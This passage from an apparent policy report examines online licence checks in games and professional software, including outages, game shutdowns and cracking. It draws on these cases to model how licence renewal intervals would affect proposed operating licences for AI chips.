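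The boycott could not have shown up in any of these figures. The count of active accounts is for September, and the boycott was in August. Playing time is a quarterly total, and the boycott lasted a week, about one-thirteenth of a quarter. If 5% of players had stayed away all week and everyone else had played as normal, the total would have dropped by about 0.4%, far too little to notice beside a 4% rise. The results do rule out a large and lasting walkout, but they don't show how many people bought a game while resenting the check, or how many would have bought more without it.

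In the PlayStation case, too, the licence check was a small part of what download buyers were choosing, alongside convenience, a new release and often a discount. Since almost any connected console passes the check in the background, the 19% growth mostly shows that people will buy a product with a check that doesn't inconvenience them. Purchases by customers with poor connections would be better evidence of tolerance, but Sony doesn't report them separately.

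Until 2028, a PlayStation owner who objects to the check can still buy most new games on disc. Discs made up 22% of full-game sales between July and September, or roughly 19 million copies, though many of those buyers probably chose them for the resale value or because they like to collect games. When Sony stops making discs for new releases, these customers will have to accept downloads, buy fewer games or switch to another machine. The Spokesman-Review's *Sony to end production of physical PlayStation discs in 2028* described Sony in July 2026 as the first big console maker to abandon discs. Microsoft's main console still took them at the time.

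## Periodic licence checks in professional software

PlayStation Plus subscribers accept a recurring check, apparently because they know they are renting their games. In May 2013, 15 days before Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One, Adobe announced that customers could only rent new versions of Photoshop and its other design software, through a subscription with a recurring online check. Adobe's customers protested too, but Adobe kept the check and still uses it.

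### How a subscription licence check works

Anyone who rents out software needs a way to cut off people who have stopped paying without interrupting those who still pay. The usual method is a licence that expires unless the software renews it. clickonetwo's *Adobe Desktop Licensing*, the documentation for a third-party tool, explains Adobe's version in detail, and other vendors' checks follow a similar sequence:

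1. The user signs in, and the computer saves an identity token, a piece of data showing that this person has signed in.
2. When the user opens a program, it sends the token to the vendor's licence server. The server confirms with a separate identity server that the token is still valid, and looks up whether the subscription is active.
3. The server returns a licence, and the computer stores it. The vendor signs the licence cryptographically, so a user who edits the expiry date makes it invalid.
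4. From then on the software renews the licence in the background. Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office, tries once a day. A customer with a working connection never notices.
5. If the software can't reach the server, it relies on the stored licence. After a while it starts warning the user to reconnect.
6. When the grace period ends, the software stops or loses some of its functions. It recovers the next time it connects, provided that somebody is still paying.

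The stored licence lets a designer work on a plane, which an always-online rule would prevent. The vendor can still end anyone's access by refusing to renew it, as Adobe said in 2019 it would do to its customers in Venezuela.

Check-ins that enforce a licence usually also send the vendor information about the customer. Microsoft says that when a computer activates, it sends data including the user's identity, the computer's name and a hardware identifier. The daily check sends codes for the installation and the customer's organisation, and customers cannot turn it off.

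Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders* sets out the company's current terms. Its programs try to validate the licence every 30 days, and annual subscribers then get 99 days of grace. The software therefore stops about 129 days after its last successful check, following a month of daily reminders and one final launch. Someone who stopped paying and stayed offline could keep working for about four months, costing Adobe roughly $200 in lost fees. Adobe can allow such a long grace period because it loses so little on each lapsed customer. An export regulator would lose much more if a diverted chip kept running that long.

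### Adobe's 2013 switch

Until 2013 most customers bought Adobe's programs outright, often in a bundle called Creative Suite. The Christian Science Monitor's *Photoshop's future* gives Creative Suite's price as $2,599. Its subscription replacement, Creative Cloud, had been available since April 2012. In its press release of 6 May, Adobe (2013) priced Creative Cloud at $49.99 a month for individuals who committed to a year and $69.99 a month per team member. Owners of older versions got a discount for the first year. Creative Suite 6 would stay on sale, but Adobe had no plans for a successor.

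In 2013 Adobe gave conflicting limits on how long annual Creative Cloud subscribers could work offline. According to StudioDaily's *Three Common Misconceptions About Adobe's Creative Cloud* (2013), Adobe's FAQ promised them a licence check every 30 days and 180 days of offline use, while an Adobe blog post gave 99 days. A commenter who seems to have worked for Adobe replied that the limit was 99 days and would soon rise to 180. In December, Roberts (2013), writing for Adobe in *Straight Talk About the Cloud*, still gave the limit as 99 days, and said month-to-month subscribers had up to 30.

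StudioDaily also corrected the mistaken belief that Creative Cloud needed a constant connection. Xbox One buyers had a similar misunderstanding that spring, but the one about Creative Cloud did little to drive the protest against Adobe. Several readers replied that the article had picked easy points to rebut and ignored their real objection, which was that they could no longer buy the software.

A customer named Schoffstall started a petition on the day of the announcement. Truthout's *Adobe's Creative Cloud Sparks Thunderous Revolt* reports that it gained more than 10,000 signatures within a week. Ten days after the announcement, Thacker (2013) compared the 15,000 signatures collected by then with a reported 12.8 million users of Adobe's creative tools and called the signers a tiny but vocal fraction. The petition, *Adobe Systems Incorporated*, finished with 49,860 supporters, about 0.4%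 of those users. That is a small share, but it is a poor measure of discontent because many unhappy customers presumably never signed.

The petition argues that small businesses and freelancers would pay more over time and that a one-time fee for permanent use was fairer. It never mentions the online check. StudioDaily's readers objected to the check mainly because it would make them keep paying. One wrote that the dispute was "less about the money and more about the tether", and another compared Adobe's customers to a carpenter whose hammer stops working when he stops renting it. Few complained that connecting once a month would be hard.

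Adobe made modest concessions but did not bring back the permanent licence for new versions. David Pogue's Scientific American column *I Have to Rent My Software Now?* reported in October 2013 that owners of an earlier Photoshop could rent the new one for $10 a month in the first year, half the normal annual-plan rate. By December, British customers could rent Photoshop with the photo organiser Lightroom for £8.78 a month, compared with £46.88 for the full set of programs (McNamee, 2014, *Adobe Creative Cloud*). The bundle was a much better deal for photographers who didn't need the other programs. It may have been a response to the protest, but a low entry price is also a common way to attract subscribers.

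Adobe had more than 500,000 paying Creative Cloud members when it announced the switch, and Roberts put the number at more than 1 million in December. Membership had doubled in seven months despite the anger over the product, but a million subscribers was still only about 8% of the reported user base. Many of the rest kept using software they had already bought. In a Consumerist reader poll, 61.2% chose the answer that they would switch when Adobe pulled Creative Suite 6 out of their "cold, dead hard drives".

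Adobe's revenue in the first few years is also hard to interpret. A new customer who would have paid $2,599 at once instead paid about $600 in the first year of a subscription, and took 52 months at $50 to reach the same total. Revenue could therefore fall at first even if no customers left. Adobe's annual revenue dipped in 2013, then grew for years. The growth can't be credited to the check alone, because Adobe also sold other products and gained customers who could never have afforded the full price. But Adobe has kept the subscription and its check for 13 years, which it would be unlikely to do if they drove away more business than they brought in.

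### Autodesk and Microsoft 365

Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers, checks more often than Adobe. According to Autodesk's *Get help with Account management*, its programs check for authorisation whenever they restart, and every 24 hours if the user leaves them open. A customer can work offline for up to 30 days. The program counts down the remaining time, shows a stronger warning in the last three days, and then stops working.

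Autodesk's 30-day offline limit doesn't protect customers whose sign-in fails. Its *User licensing authorization* explains that if the licensing service fails, Autodesk issues temporary licences lasting up to four hours and replaces them until the service recovers. Customers who already have a program open can keep using it for up to 24 hours first. But if the identity service fails, anyone without a valid access token can't get in at all, and a token lasts an hour at most. Adobe's generous offline limit also didn't protect some of its customers during a login outage in May 2014.

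Microsoft 365 has the same 30-day limit as Autodesk but a milder penalty. Past the limit, it enters "reduced functionality mode", in which people can view and print documents but can't create or edit them. Microsoft's contract terms require devices with shared-device licences to connect only every 90 days.

| | Adobe Creative Cloud | Autodesk | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the software tries to check | Every 30 days | At each restart and every 24 hours while open | Daily |
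| Longest time without a successful check | About 129 days (annual plan); up to about 60 (monthly plan) | 30 days | 30 days, or 90 for device licences |
| What happens then | One last launch, then no access | The program stops working | Viewing and printing only |

Adobe's documents aren't entirely consistent. Its *Named User Licensing overview*, written for organisations, requires computers to connect at least once every 30 days and doesn't mention the grace period, so a cautious IT department would plan for 30 days.

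Microsoft allows some enterprise customers up to 180 days offline, with a warning when 15 days remain. According to a Microsoft announcement, it offered this option because people in government, oil and gas, manufacturing and scientific research sometimes work for months without a connection. Even this limit does not help a computer that can never connect, such as one on a military or bank network. For computers with no internet access, Microsoft's 2024 guidance recommended a different edition of Office, which an organisation can activate through a relay licence server on its own premises that answers checks in place of the vendor's server. Autodesk (2021) offered US government customers a similar arrangement, with the licences on the customer's network and no connection to Autodesk.

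Adobe's equivalent for secure networks is called feature-restricted licensing. In the version for disconnected machines, described in Adobe (2021), an administrator installs a signed licence with the software, and it lasts until 99 days after the customer's contract ends. The grace period was 30 days for licences deployed before 15 March 2021, according to *JELA3 Renewal Steps*, a guide from the reseller Carahsoft. Each time the software starts, it tries to look up an internet address that contains the licence's identifier. On a properly isolated machine, the lookup fails and nothing happens. If it succeeds, Adobe learns that a customer has used an offline licence on a connected computer, but the program keeps running.

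Chip regulators might want a similar combination of an offline licence that enforces a time limit and a reporting check that flags misuse. But the reporting check works only if the machine eventually goes online, and a smuggler would keep it offline.

Access to these offline options often depends on the type of customer. Adobe's *Create FRL packages* limits feature-restricted licensing to enterprise customers. In *Inquiry About Using Adobe Acrobat in an Offline Environment (Internal network)* (2025), a post on Adobe's forum, a London bank with an isolated network said it couldn't use another offline method because Adobe provided that method only to enterprise and educational customers. Autodesk customers had the same difficulty. In *Autodesk on computers without internet access*, devin_m asked how to use the company's subscriptions on machines with no connection. Another customer later replied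 that a reseller had found no solution and that his company was now looking at DraftSight, a rival program it could license permanently.

### Why professionals stayed

Adobe's long grace period helps explain why customers tolerated the licence check, but not why they accepted the subscription. A photographer could spend three months in the field without losing Photoshop, and few customers go that long without a connection. Their main objection was to paying indefinitely, which no grace period would have changed. One StudioDaily reader said that even 180 days made no difference, because Adobe could still disable the software of anyone who stopped paying.

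A shortage of acceptable substitutes explains more. The petition linked to two rivals, Pixelmator and CorelDraw, and StudioDaily's readers suggested others. On a forum for type designers, one participant asked why more people weren't calling for alternatives to Adobe. James Puckett replied, in *Petition* (2013), that they had all tried free programs such as GIMP, Inkscape and Scribus to save money. If he was right, Adobe's customers knew about the alternatives and had rejected them.

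Video editors had better options, including Avid, Sony Vegas and Apple's Final Cut Pro X, and several of the readers who threatened to leave Adobe were video editors. If substitutes were decisive, Adobe should have lost a larger share of its video customers than of its Photoshop customers. Its published subscriber totals don't separate the two groups, so they don't show whether it did. The Autodesk customer considering DraftSight fits the pattern, but one company is weak evidence. Cracked copies, which Consumerist reported soon after the new Photoshop appeared, gave some people another alternative, but a design agency could hardly rely on them.

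Existing files and training made it even harder to leave. Mac Performance Guide's *Imprecision on Adobe Cloud* (2012) pointed out that some Adobe file types would not open after a subscription ended unless the customer found another computer with the right Adobe program or alternative software. A designer who left would therefore lose easy access to old projects, which clients often want revised. StudioDaily's readers raised the same problem, and one contrasted Adobe's programs with a rented camera lens, which a film-maker can return without losing the footage.

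File formats don't explain why people first subscribed, because in 2013 an owner of Creative Suite 6 could open every file they had ever made without paying Adobe again. Subscribers became dependent as they saved new work in newer versions. Meanwhile, the old copy became less useful. Pogue warned that it would eventually stop working with new versions of Windows and Mac OS, and that without updates it couldn't open unprocessed images from new camera models. Refusing to subscribe was easy in the first month but became harder every year. Training also made refusing harder. A teacher who commented at StudioDaily required students to buy Adobe's full suite in their third year of college and keep using it after graduation, so they would start work already knowing Adobe's programs.

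The idea that professionals stayed because their employers paid is less convincing. It explains why a salaried designer might not care about the price, but the employer still had to decide to pay, and employers complained too. The IT director of *Washingtonian* magazine expected its annual payments to Adobe to rise from $4,700 to more than $24,000 (Design2ools, 2013, reposting an article about the change). The office had 15 Creative Suite licences and 50 for InCopy, an editing program. An organisation facing a fivefold increase had a strong reason to look for alternatives. If it stayed, the likely reason was again that its staff, files and production process depended on Adobe. Freelancers had no employer to absorb the cost.

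Some customers also stayed because subscribing was cheaper for them. A freelancer who commented at StudioDaily had been stuck on old versions for years because the full suite cost too much, and subscribed as soon as it was possible. Subscribing cost more for people who already owned the software and seldom upgraded. At the prices one commenter recalled, buying Adobe's video suite for $1,800 and upgrading every second year for about $375 would cost $3,300 over ten years, while renting it at $50 a month would cost $6,000. Customers who had been content to skip upgrades had the most to lose, and the petition probably overrepresents them.

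The evidence therefore best supports the view that professionals accepted the subscription because they had no good substitutes, and stayed because of their files and training. This evidence is mostly anecdotal. Comment threads attract angry people, and customers who subscribed without complaint had little reason to explain why.

### Renting and owning

Even before 2013, Adobe's customers legally held only a licence. But, as Pogue observed, they paid once and could use the program for as long as it ran, so it felt like a purchase. Copies of Creative Suite 6 already sold kept working under that arrangement, and Adobe introduced the recurring check only with its new product, which it openly sold by the month.

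The Xbox One check would have applied to things people expected to own, while Adobe's customers rent software from a supplier that is hard to replace. Adobe's success is therefore weak evidence that buyers would accept a recurring check on something they had paid for in full.

Neoclouds own their chips, as Xbox buyers own their consoles, but they would find it about as hard to leave Nvidia as Photoshop users found it to leave Adobe, because their engineers have written code for Nvidia's chips and their customers ask for those chips by name. The effect of an operating licence like the one Foster proposes would depend largely on whether it covered chips they already had. If it covered only future generations, a neocloud could refuse the licence and keep running its old chips, as some Adobe customers kept running Creative Suite 6, until the old chips were too slow to compete.

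## Server outages: how checks fail paying customers

A neocloud that accepted an operating licence on its next chips would need a working licence server each time the licence came up for renewal. Customers of games and professional software have depended on such servers for two decades, and the servers have failed repeatedly, usually for reasons unrelated to whether customers had paid.

If a product gets no reply to an enforcing check, it cannot distinguish a paying customer whose vendor's server has crashed from a thief who has unplugged the network cable, so the vendor has to choose one response for both. A check "fails open" if the product keeps working without a reply and "fails closed" if it stops. A pirate can defeat a check that fails open by blocking the vendor's address in a firewall. A check that fails closed makes the server a single point of failure, so an outage stops everything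 that depends on it. Outsiders can also cause an outage, as attackers did in 2010 when they overloaded Ubisoft's servers and locked out people who had bought its games.

With a grace period, the check fails open for a limited time and then fails closed. How well this protects customers depends on how long the outage lasts, when renewals are due and, in some cases, whether the server gives no response or an incorrect one.

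### Windows Genuine Advantage, August 2007

Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA) was Microsoft's programme for detecting pirated copies of Windows. Even after activation, a copy could face further checks, which Microsoft called validation. On Friday 24 August 2007, these checks began to reject genuine copies. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers, which lacked a recent upgrade to their handling of encrypted product keys.

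Staff reversed the change, and activation recovered in under 30 minutes. They expected validation to recover at the same time, but it didn't, and they lacked the monitoring to detect this. The fault lasted nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday to about 11:15 the next morning. Microsoft counted fewer than 12,000 affected systems worldwide. Most Windows users were unaffected because their computers didn't validate during those hours.

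Affected customers could still use their computers. On Windows Vista they lost the Aero visual interface, optional updates, and ReadyBoost, a feature that used flash memory to speed up the machine. Windows Defender, the security program, still detected every threat but removed only severe ones. They also saw a message on the desktop that their copy was not genuine. A software consultant in Germany commented on Microsoft's post that he had assumed his son or his daughter's friend had stolen his licence key. He accused them both, then spent two hours on the telephone and online trying to fix the problem.

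Microsoft had designed WGA to fail open, so every copy would pass if its servers were unreachable. That protection didn't help here because the servers did reply, but wrongly refused valid copies. Another commenter reasonably asked why Microsoft hadn't just disconnected the servers during the repair, which would have let every copy pass. Because the servers had kept responding, Microsoft insisted that the event was not an outage, which Cherry (2007) held against the company in *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*. The distinction mattered little to customers, but it should matter to anyone designing a check, because a grace period for unreachable servers doesn't cover mistaken refusals. Those need a separate rule, as VMware's customers did in 2008, when a fault in its software rejected valid licences.

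Even after the servers were repaired, each affected user had to visit Microsoft's website and validate again. At least one support worker wrongly said that the problem would last until Tuesday. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* describes an earlier server bug, in October 2006, that also flagged genuine systems as pirated.

Vista's full penalty was much harsher than what these customers experienced. In "reduced functionality mode", a user could do little more than browse the web for an hour before Windows logged them out. The August fault didn't put anyone into this mode, but Microsoft removed the mode in Vista's first service pack, released in early 2008. After that, a copy that failed the check showed a black desktop background and repeated reminders but otherwise kept working. Microsoft attributed the change to customer feedback. The August failure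 may have influenced it, though the timing alone doesn't establish that.

### *Diablo III* and *SimCity*

Always-online games have no stored licence to fall back on, so a server failure stops them at once. When *Diablo III* went on sale on 15 May 2012, Blizzard's servers could not handle the number of people trying to log in. Players saw "Error 37", a message that the servers were busy. Blizzard took the servers down for repairs, but the login problems returned on following nights. Complaints in South Korea continued into June.

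The outage locked out solo players as well as people playing with others. Blizzard kept characters and items on its own servers, partly to prevent cheating and partly because it planned an auction house where players could trade items for real money. It postponed the auction house after the launch and closed it in 2014. When *Diablo III* reached the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360 in September 2013, owners could play it offline, so the game itself didn't need the connection.

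Blizzard reported selling more than 3.5 million copies of Diablo III in the first 24 hours and 6.3 million in the first week, a record for a PC game at the time. By the end of 2012 it had sold more than 12 million. The first-day figure is poor evidence that customers didn't mind the outages, because many had paid before they could know the servers would fail. The later sales are more informative. People kept buying the game after weeks of bad publicity, probably because they expected Blizzard to fix the servers, which it largely did.

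South Korea's Fair Trade Commission investigated Blizzard's local office after players complained that they couldn't get refunds, and Blizzard then offered refunds to Korean players who hadn't progressed far in the game. Germany's federation of consumer organisations objected that the packaging didn't explain the online requirement clearly enough. In France, the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir gathered complaints and demanded a permanent fix and compensation. None of the three obtained an offline mode for the PC version.

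*SimCity* failed in the same way ten months later. Electronic Arts (EA) released it in North America on 5 March 2013, and over the following days players waited in queues, lost their connections or found that their cities hadn't saved. EA added servers and temporarily switched off some features, including the fastest game speed, to reduce the load. Amazon stopped selling the download version for a time. The worst was over after about a week, and EA gave early buyers a free game from a list of its other titles.

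People who wanted to build a single *SimCity* city alone couldn't see why they needed a server. Lucy Bradshaw, who ran the EA studio Maxis, answered that the servers did a significant share of the game's calculations and that an offline version would take substantial engineering work. An anonymous Maxis employee told the website Rock Paper Shotgun that the servers did none of the simulation for a single city. Journalists then disconnected their computers and found that a city kept running for about 20 minutes before the game ejected them, and a modder showed how to remove the time limit. In effect, the game had a 20-minute grace period, which was long enough to cover a brief fault in a home router but not a week of overloaded servers.

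Bradshaw conceded that Maxis could have built an offline mode, but said it didn't fit the studio's vision of connected cities. Maxis released one in March 2014, a year after the launch, and said the work had taken more than six months. The simulation could run without servers, as players had claimed, but Maxis had designed saving and regional trade around them, and undoing that took time. A chipmaker that built an operating licence deep into its firmware might also take a long time to remove it, even if everyone agreed that it should.

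### Adobe's sign-in failure, May 2014

A stored licence and a long grace period should have protected Adobe's subscribers from a short outage, and did protect most of them. On 14 May 2014, failed database maintenance disabled every Adobe service that required a login. Printweek reports that Adobe first acknowledged the problem at 2:22 p.m. Pacific time and announced that it had found the cause at 10:26 the next morning. Service returned at about 5 p.m., according to Adobe's statement to TNW (2014). Estimates of the outage's length range from about 24 hours to the 28 given by Mel Martin (2014). Creative Cloud had 1.8 million subscribers by then, according to *Adobe's Creative Cloud suffers lengthy outage* (2014).

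Accounts differ on how many customers could work during Adobe's Creative Cloud outage. BBC's *Adobe apologises for global Creative Cloud failure* reports that people already using downloaded software offline had no trouble, but those who relied on online storage or wanted to download something were affected. Reagan (2014), in *Adobe Creative Cloud Glitch Locks Out Users from Apps*, describes many paying users who could not open their programs, some with deadlines that day.

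The stored licence probably explains the difference. Signed-in computers could rely on theirs, but a computer without one had to sign in, which was impossible during the outage. The people locked out would have included those setting up a new machine and anyone who had signed out. Dice (2014) warned customers that signing out during the outage would lock them out, yet signing out and back in is a common first response to a login fault. Nobody published a count of the people locked out, and Adobe offered no compensation at the time.

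Adobe still hasn't fully removed the weakness. Its current help page, *Can't access Creative Cloud services*, says that customers can download programs during an outage but may have to wait to open them. A grace period protects only a customer who already holds a licence, so it doesn't help someone setting up a new computer. In a data center, the equivalent of the new computer is a newly delivered chip or a replacement for a failed one, and large operators install these all the time.

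### How much work an outage stops

These cases differ partly because the checks had different intervals, and a simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose each device's licence lasts T hours and is renewed only when it expires, expiry times are spread evenly, and the server fails for D hours, where D is no longer than T.

A device whose licence expires s hours into the outage stops for the remaining D − s hours. By the end of the outage, D/T of all devices have stopped. Their stoppages are spread evenly between zero and D hours, so they average D/2 hours. The mean loss across all devices is the product, D²/(2T) hours.

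A 24-hour outage locks customers out for an average of 12 hours each if the software must check in every 24 hours, but only 24 minutes if it must check in every 30 days. If Adobe's 1.8 million subscribers had been on a 30-day interval with no grace period, a 27-hour outage would have locked out about 67,500 of them through expired checks alone.

Because D is squared, one long outage does more damage than several short ones of the same total length. With a 30-day check-in interval, each device loses an average of 48 minutes to two separate 24-hour outages, but 96 minutes to a single 48-hour outage. An operator with a limited reliability budget should therefore prioritize restoring the server quickly over preventing every brief fault.

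Renewing licences early removes most of the problem. Suppose a licence is valid for a time L and the device renews it every r, well before it expires. When the server fails, every device has at least L − r left, so an outage shorter than that stops nobody. A 30-day licence renewed daily can run for 29 days without a server. Adobe's annual plan, with a check every 30 days and a final limit of about 129, can run for about 99 days.

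Early renewal also does not weaken the issuer's control over lapsed or diverted products. A thief who takes a device immediately after a renewal has L days of use, whether the owner had been renewing daily or monthly. For a fixed L, more frequent renewal therefore protects honest customers better without helping the thief. A chip regulator worried about diversion should shorten L, and could make up much of the lost protection against outages by also reducing r. For example, a seven-day licence renewed every day would withstand a six-day outage.

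More frequent contact has a drawback, though, if the server wrongly refuses renewals. If each device stops as soon as it is refused, a 20-hour fault like the one in 2007 would stop 83% of devices with daily renewals, but less than 3% with renewals every 30 days. The obvious solution is to let a refused device keep using its stored licence until it expires, while it continues to request a renewal. But then the issuer can't cut anyone off before their licence expires, which an export regulator would want to do on discovering a smuggler.

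The model also assumes that every device renews the moment the server returns. *Diablo III* and *SimCity* failed because too many customers connected at once, and an outage creates a similar rush. If licences last 24 hours and the server is down for a full day, every device needs a new licence as soon as service resumes. Unless the issuer gives the new licences different lengths, they will all expire together the next day, and a one-hour fault then could stop the entire fleet.

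### Why a cluster loses more

A designer whose copy of Photoshop stops working can borrow a colleague's computer. But AI developers often train a model on hundreds or thousands of chips that exchange results after every step, so if one chip stops, the others have to wait for it. The operator's risk therefore depends on the chance that at least one chip in the job loses its licence.

A job that needs n chips survives an outage only if all of them keep running. If each chip has a probability p of stopping during the outage and their expiry times are independent, the job survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 24-hour outage and a 30-day check-in interval, p = 1/30. A 100-chip job then has a (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or 3.4%, chance of surviving, even though about 97% of the chips still have valid licences when the outage ends.

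The loss of working time is also much larger. The first of the 100 licences typically expires about seven hours into the outage, and all 100 chips then sit idle until the server returns. The table gives the results for a 24-hour outage, assuming that chips renew their licences only at expiry, that the job has no spare chips, and that it restarts as soon as the server does.

| Interval | Share of chips stopped | Mean loss per chip working alone | Chance that a 100-chip job stops | Mean loss for the job |
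|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 100% | 12 hours | 100% | 23.8 hours |
| 7 days | 14.3% | 1.7 hours | almost 100% | 22.3 hours |
| 30 days | 3.3% | 24 minutes | 97% | 17.1 hours |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 8 minutes | 67% | 9.5 hours |
| 1 year | 0.3% | 2 minutes | 24% | 3.0 hours |

A 30-day interval would hardly affect Photoshop users, but a 100-chip job would lose an average of 17 hours. Even with annual licences, the job would have a one-in-four chance of being stopped. A 1,000-chip job with 30-day licences is practically certain to be interrupted. The actual losses would be somewhat higher than the table shows, because an interrupted training run normally restarts from its last saved checkpoint and has to repeat any work done since.

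Operators could reduce these losses without changing the interval. They could keep spare chips, and nine would be enough for the 100-chip job more than 99% of the time. They could also give every chip in a cluster the same expiry time, reducing the chance of stopping from 97% to 3.3%, but if the job did stop, all the chips would stop together. Early renewal is better than either, since no chip stops until the outage lasts longer than L − r. Hand-delivered licences like those Petrie proposed give a similar margin if they arrive a few weeks before the old ones expire.

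A check-in used only for reporting causes none of this. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service or a landmark server fails for a day, the 100-chip job keeps running and the mean loss is zero at any check-in interval. The main risk is that the people reading the records forget their own server was down and mistake thousands of missing reports for diverted chips.

### When the server never comes back

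Some outages are permanent because the company ends the service. In the model, D has no limit, so every device eventually stops working, and a grace period or early renewal can only delay this.

The best-known example is Ubisoft's 2014 racing game *The Crew*, which was designed to need a server even for people driving alone. According to GamingOnLinux's *French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sues Ubisoft over The Crew shutdown* (2026), Ubisoft withdrew the game from sale in December 2023, switched off the servers in March 2024, and then began removing the game from buyers' accounts, so they could no longer install it. Someone who bought a copy in its last weeks on sale had about four months to use it. Fans got a modified version running in 2025, according to PC Gamer's *France's 'leading consumer association,' backed by Stop Killing Games, sues Ubisoft*.

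The shutdown led Ross Scott, an American YouTuber, to start a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its main effort in Europe was a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gathers a million valid signatures across enough member states. The petition gathered over 1.29 million, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026).

The organisers' text, which the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) reproduces, calls on publishers to leave a game in a playable state when they end support. It doesn't ask them to keep servers running or give up their intellectual property. In hearings, the organisers added that they wanted the rule to cover only games not yet made. Designing a game from the start to run without its publisher is much cheaper than altering it ten years later,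 as Maxis's six months of work on *SimCity* suggests.

The Commission turned them down on 16 June 2026. It declined to propose a legal duty to keep games playable, partly because copyright lets rights holders decide how others may use their work. Digitec's *The 'Stop Killing Games' initiative has failed in the EU* lists its other reasons, including publishers' freedom to conduct business, the protection of trade secrets and the security risks of privately run servers. The security argument has some force for games with online play, since somebody has to maintain the private servers, but much less for games that people could play alone offline.

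Instead of a law, the Commission offered talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for ending games. The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (2026) reports that the code might encourage clearer warnings at the point of sale but wouldn't require offline modes or tools for private servers. The Commission also pointed to existing rights. In the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), Commissioner Michael McGrath says players should get an appropriate refund if a publisher ends a game earlier than its contract states or than they could reasonably expect. That standard seems to favour someone who bought *The Crew* in November 2023 over someone who had played it since 2014, but a court would have to decide what a player could reasonably expect.

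UFC-Que Choisir, the group that had complained about *Diablo III*, sued Ubisoft over *The Crew* on 31 March 2026, so a French court may soon have to rule on publishers' obligations. The group also wants the court to remove contract terms that let publishers end a game without warning or recourse, but it isn't asking for *The Crew* to be restored.

After the Commission's refusal, the campaign turned to amending the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). The Commission published its proposal in November. The measures summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Come On Now, Play Fair* (2026) cover manipulative design, virtual currencies, gambling-like features and subscriptions, and none would require a publisher to leave a game playable. Supporters had tried to raise the subject in the Commission's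 2025 consultation, where a journalist counted 789 mentions of Stop Killing Games in the 4,325 responses, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Just five games developers and publishers responded to the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on the proposal until at least 14 January 2027, after which the European Parliament and member states can still amend it.

The campaign came closer in California, where a bill, AB 1921, would have required publishers to give 60 days' notice of a shutdown and then provide a version that works without their servers, update the existing game to run offline, or refund the full price. VGC's *US bill requiring paid games to be playable after they shut down* reports that it passed the state Assembly by 43 votes to 16. Holt's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (2026) reports that it then stalled in a Senate committee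 in June 2026, with four votes in favour, three against and four abstentions. Congressman Ritchie Torres of New York has since announced a federal bill that would also require offline modes (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *Power To The Players?*, 2026).

VGC gives the fighting game *MultiVersus* as an example of how a publisher can end a game decently. Before Warner Bros. shut it down in May 2025, anyone who logged in during its last four months received an offline version with everything they had earned or bought. Even this remedy required a check-in, so players who were away for those months missed it.

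An authority that licensed AI chips could do the same by issuing a last licence with no expiry date, if it still had the signing key and staff who knew how to use it. Warner Bros. lost nothing by letting people keep a game it no longer sold, but an export regulator might prefer old chips to stop working when their owners sell them on. Buyers would need this settled in the licence terms before they paid for the chips, because they would have nobody to ask for a renewal once the issuer closed its server.

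## Cracking: what defeats a check and what it costs the seller

Once a product's servers have closed, the buyers' only remedy that doesn't need the maker's cooperation is a crack, a modification that makes the product work without the check its maker intended. Fans modified *The Crew* to revive it in 2025. Since October 2015, US copyright rules have let people get round the online check on a game with a single-player mode once its servers have been closed for six months. Most cracks appear while the product is still on sale and serve people who haven't paid for it.

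### Local checks and server-held functions

In an ordinary single-player game, the check only determines whether the rest of the program may run. The check may involve the seller's server, which may sign its replies so that nobody can forge them, but the code that acts on those replies is on the customer's own computer. Someone with enough skill and patience can change that code so that the game runs whatever the reply. The seller can make this work slow and unpleasant but can't rule it out, because the customer has already downloaded everything needed to play.

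A product takes longer to crack if part of it runs only on the seller's servers. Someone who removes the login from an online game has a program with no opponents, no saved characters and perhaps no world. To make the game work, they must also replace whatever the server did. How long this takes depends on how much the server did, whether it is still running, and how many skilled people care about the game. Electronic Arts closed its strategy game *BattleForge* in 2013. Fans had made progress on a replacement server by 2017 and restored the full game in 2021. As of 2024, nobody had fully restored *Darkspore*, which the company shut down in 2016.

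A seller gets this protection only if the server does something that players need, and *SimCity* could simulate a single city without one. Marcin Iwiński, who ran the Polish games company CD Projekt, thought that online features would make the whole argument about DRM irrelevant. He said in PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) that pirates would miss the social part of a game, so pirating it would often make no sense. His reasoning holds for games that people play together but much less for single-player stories, and publishers of single-player games were still paying for copy protection ten years later.

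### Ubisoft's always-online games, 2010–2012

In early 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft tried to protect single-player games by requiring a constant connection to its servers during play. The first two were the PC versions of *Silent Hunter 5*, a submarine simulation, and *Assassin's Creed II*, a historical adventure. If the connection dropped, the game halted and sent the player back to the last checkpoint or save, depending on the game. Someone playing alone could therefore lose progress because a home router failed for a few seconds.

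The servers failed almost immediately. In early March 2010, attackers flooded them with traffic, and paying customers had trouble playing *Silent Hunter 5* and *Assassin's Creed II* for several days. *Silent Hunter 5* had reportedly been cracked on its first day on sale. If that report was right, people with pirated copies could keep playing during the attack while buyers had trouble. *Assassin's Creed II* was not cracked until the day of its release in Japan.

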